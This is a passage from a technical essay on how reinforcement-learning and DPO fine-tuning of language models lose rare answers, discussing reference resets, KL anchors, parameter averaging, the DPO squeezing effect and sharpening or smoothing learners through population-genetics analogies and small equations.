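*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) replaces the fixed constraint with one that depends on output quality. The reference model makes minimal corrections to the current model's outputs, and training pulls the model toward the corrected versions. Good outputs need few corrections, so the pull weakens as outputs improve. In dialogue and coding, this led to higher rewards than a static penalty, even though the models moved far from the reference. Like refreshing, it removes the fixed pull toward the initial model's probabilities,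 so it doesn't guarantee that rare answers survive.

### Can a reset bring back lost answers?

If Muller's ratchet applies, a reset should not restore anything the current model has lost. *Scaling Up RL* gives the most detailed record of a long run with resets, though it measures accuracy, not lost answers.

The model was trained in eight consecutive runs on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and, from the third run, instruction-following. The researchers reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply, then recovered after a reset. The final model scored about 15 percentage points higher than the starting model on maths and 55 points higher on logic puzzles.

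Each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, which could itself have restored stability. Between runs, the researchers also added data, penalized answers that failed to end, changed the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 32 and back, and doubled the length limit. Because they reset when performance was poor, some recovery might have followed without a reset.

The explanation that the KL term grew until it dominated the loss is also hard to reconcile with exact selection. To solve every time a problem that the initial model solves one time in 100, a model needs a KL divergence of only $\log 100$, or 4.6. At a weight of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.0005, while the reward rises by 0.99. If the penalty did become important, the model must have moved much further from the initial model than selection required, or the reward signal must have nearly vanished.

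In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) tested resets in a simulation of repeated retraining without preferences. A population that adopted its own narrowed output as the new reference never recovered the items it had lost, whatever "real" data it later received. This can hold only if the later data come from the narrowed reference, because samples from the original distribution would bring lost items back, as Gilestro's formula for fresh data implies.

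Lost answers could return more easily in language models than in the simulation. The best evidence so far comes from Li and colleagues, who found that only 2.6 percent of rare solution methods recovered within 200 updates in runs that kept the initial model as the reference. A direct test would record which correct answers disappear before a reset, then count how many return with the old reference and with the new one.

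### Pulling the parameters back

Developers can also anchor a model by averaging parameters. WARP, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, uses a running average of the model as a moving reference, merges several separately trained models, and then moves the result partway back toward the starting model. It repeats these steps, starting each round from the previous round's final model.

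It matters which model the pull is toward. Assume that averaging parameters averages log-probabilities, which is roughly true for small changes. If each round ends by moving a fraction $a$ of the way back to the original model, the log-odds between two responses follow

$$\ell_{t+1}=(1-a)(\ell_t+\eta\Delta)+a\,\ell_{\text{ref}}.$$

This is a KL anchor with blending last, and it has a stable equilibrium. If the pull is instead toward the round's own starting point, the rule becomes $\ell_{t+1}=\ell_t+(1-a)\,\eta\Delta$. The log-odds then change less in each round, but nothing stops them from growing, so this pull would slow collapse without preventing it.

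*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a lasting anchor can be necessary. The paper first updated the reference periodically, as Gorbatovski and colleagues had done for text, but the image model lost its ability to produce plausible pictures. It fixed this by letting the reference move only while it stayed within a set distance of the original model. *TPMM-DPO* merges models for a related purpose, to stop errors from passing from one reference to the next.

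Gilestro tested merging with an ancestor in small language models that learned one new skill in each of six generations. Models that never merged ended with an average accuracy of 80 percent, compared with 66 percent for those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier and 27 percent for those that merged with a contemporary from another lineage. The pull back toward the ancestor therefore reduced accuracy, but much less than merging with a contemporary did. The experiment used supervised learning and measured skills, so it provides little evidence about the variety of answers to a single prompt.

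### Responses that share parameters

The equations treat each response as a separate type. In a network, training on one response changes others. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with respect to the network's parameters. A small step of size $\delta$ on response $z$, whose reward is $A$ above average, changes the log-probability of $y$ by about

$$\delta\,A\;g(y)\cdot g(z).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, $y$ rises with $z$ whatever its own reward.

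Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a neutral or mildly harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. In a language model, the simplest case is a group of responses that share an opening. If training raises the probability of a first token from 0.5 to 0.7, every response that begins with it becomes 1.4 times as likely, unless the probabilities of later tokens also change. Habits of style, length and format can spread in the same way, which would help explain how a model could move much further from its reference model than its gain in reward requires.

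Sharing can also protect diversity. A correct answer that no longer appears in the samples may become more likely again when training rewards similar answers, so its loss, unlike the loss of a gene, need not be permanent.

### Rare answers learn slowly

In an exact round, a reward advantage adds the same amount to a response's log-odds whether the response is common or rare. In an ordinary gradient step, the amount depends on the response's probability. If a table has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the better one has probability $p$, a step of size $\delta$ changes its log-odds by $2\delta\,p(1-p)$. That is $0.5\,\delta$ when $p=0.5$ but only $0.002\,\delta$ when $p=0.001$.

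If every round stopped short by the same fraction, training would take longer but end at the same equilibrium. But rare responses fall furthest short, so a run of limited length favours responses that were already common. The equations therefore overestimate how quickly a rare but excellent response can spread.

DPO slows down for another reason. It gives each comparison a weight that starts at one half when the model equals its reference and shrinks as the model's preference for the chosen response grows. The weight is below 1 percent at a scaled margin of 5. Refreshing the reference restores the weight to one half. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that without a refresh, a model that has begun to lower the probability of good responses has trouble reversing this. In their small test problem, averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences that were in neither the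 chosen nor the rejected data, and a moving reference reduced this shift.

### The squeezing effect

DPO is supposed to make chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that, in practice, the probabilities of both usually fall. Some of the lost probability goes to responses the model already favoured, a shift that Ren and Sutherland named the "squeezing effect" in 2025.

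It comes from the softmax function. A gradient step that pushes down one token lowers that token's score and raises every score in proportion to the token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains most. A step of size 1 against token D in the following example changes the probabilities like this:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
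| D | 1% | 0.2% |

Only D received a negative signal, but B and C also lost more than a quarter of their probability. Selection against D alone would have left the ratios between A, B and C unchanged.

In a simple table of complete responses, DPO would not cause squeezing, because the side effects of pushing the chosen response up and the rejected one down cancel exactly. In a language model, the two responses soon diverge. After that, DPO pushes down each token of the rejected response in a context that the chosen response never reaches, so the side effects no longer cancel. Squeezing should be strongest when the rejected tokens are already unlikely, as happens when a developer reuses old comparisons between responses that the current model would no longer produce.

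### Learners that smooth or sharpen

Even without selection, a network does not copy its training data exactly. Gilestro measured this error by retraining several kinds of small network on their own output and comparing them with the Wright-Fisher model. Two generators of text-like sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator sharpened the distribution, favouring items that were already common, and lost diversity faster than drift predicts.

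One extra parameter was enough to reproduce either error. If $\hat p$ is the distribution of the training sample, a smoothing learner produces

$$p'(y)=(1-\mu)\,\hat p(y)+\mu\,p_{\text{prior}}(y),$$

and a sharpening learner produces

$$p'(y)\propto\hat p(y)^{1/T},\qquad T<1.$$

Smoothing is mutation at rate $\mu$ toward the network's built-in expectations, $p_{\text{prior}}$, which may differ from the initial model. It preserves rare items but also creates spurious ones, so counting the surviving items underestimates how much a smoothing network has degraded. Gilestro therefore measured the KL divergence from the true distribution.

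Sharpening acts like a sampling temperature below 1. With $T=0.9$, the log-odds between any two items grow by 11 percent per round. A 60–40 split becomes 76–24 after ten rounds and 97–3 after twenty, even if both items have the same reward and there is no sampling noise.

Gilestro's image generator, trained on handwritten digits, went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Adding about 10 percent real data per generation preserved all thirty, whereas the exact model needed 5 percent. Gilestro attributes the difference to sharpening, but the two percentages don't cleanly measure that bias. The exact model's target was to keep 95 percent of diversity, not every kind, and by Gilestro's own rule the number of real samples matters, not their share.

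Sharpening changes what an anchor has to do. If a KL-anchored round ends with sharpening, the log-odds follow

$$\ell_{t+1}=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell_t+a\,\ell_{\text{ref}}+\eta\Delta}{T},$$

which settles down only if $a>1-T$. At $T=0.9$, any anchor weight below 0.1 allows one of two equally good answers to take over. At a weight of 0.2, an initial 60–40 split settles at 69–31 instead of staying where it was. The exact equations, by contrast, give a stable balance at every positive weight.

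Gilestro did not measure this bias in preference-trained language models. A developer could estimate it by retraining a model on a large, unselected sample of its own responses and checking whether the common responses become more common. This would give $T$ or $\mu$ for that model and training method before the developer applies any reward.
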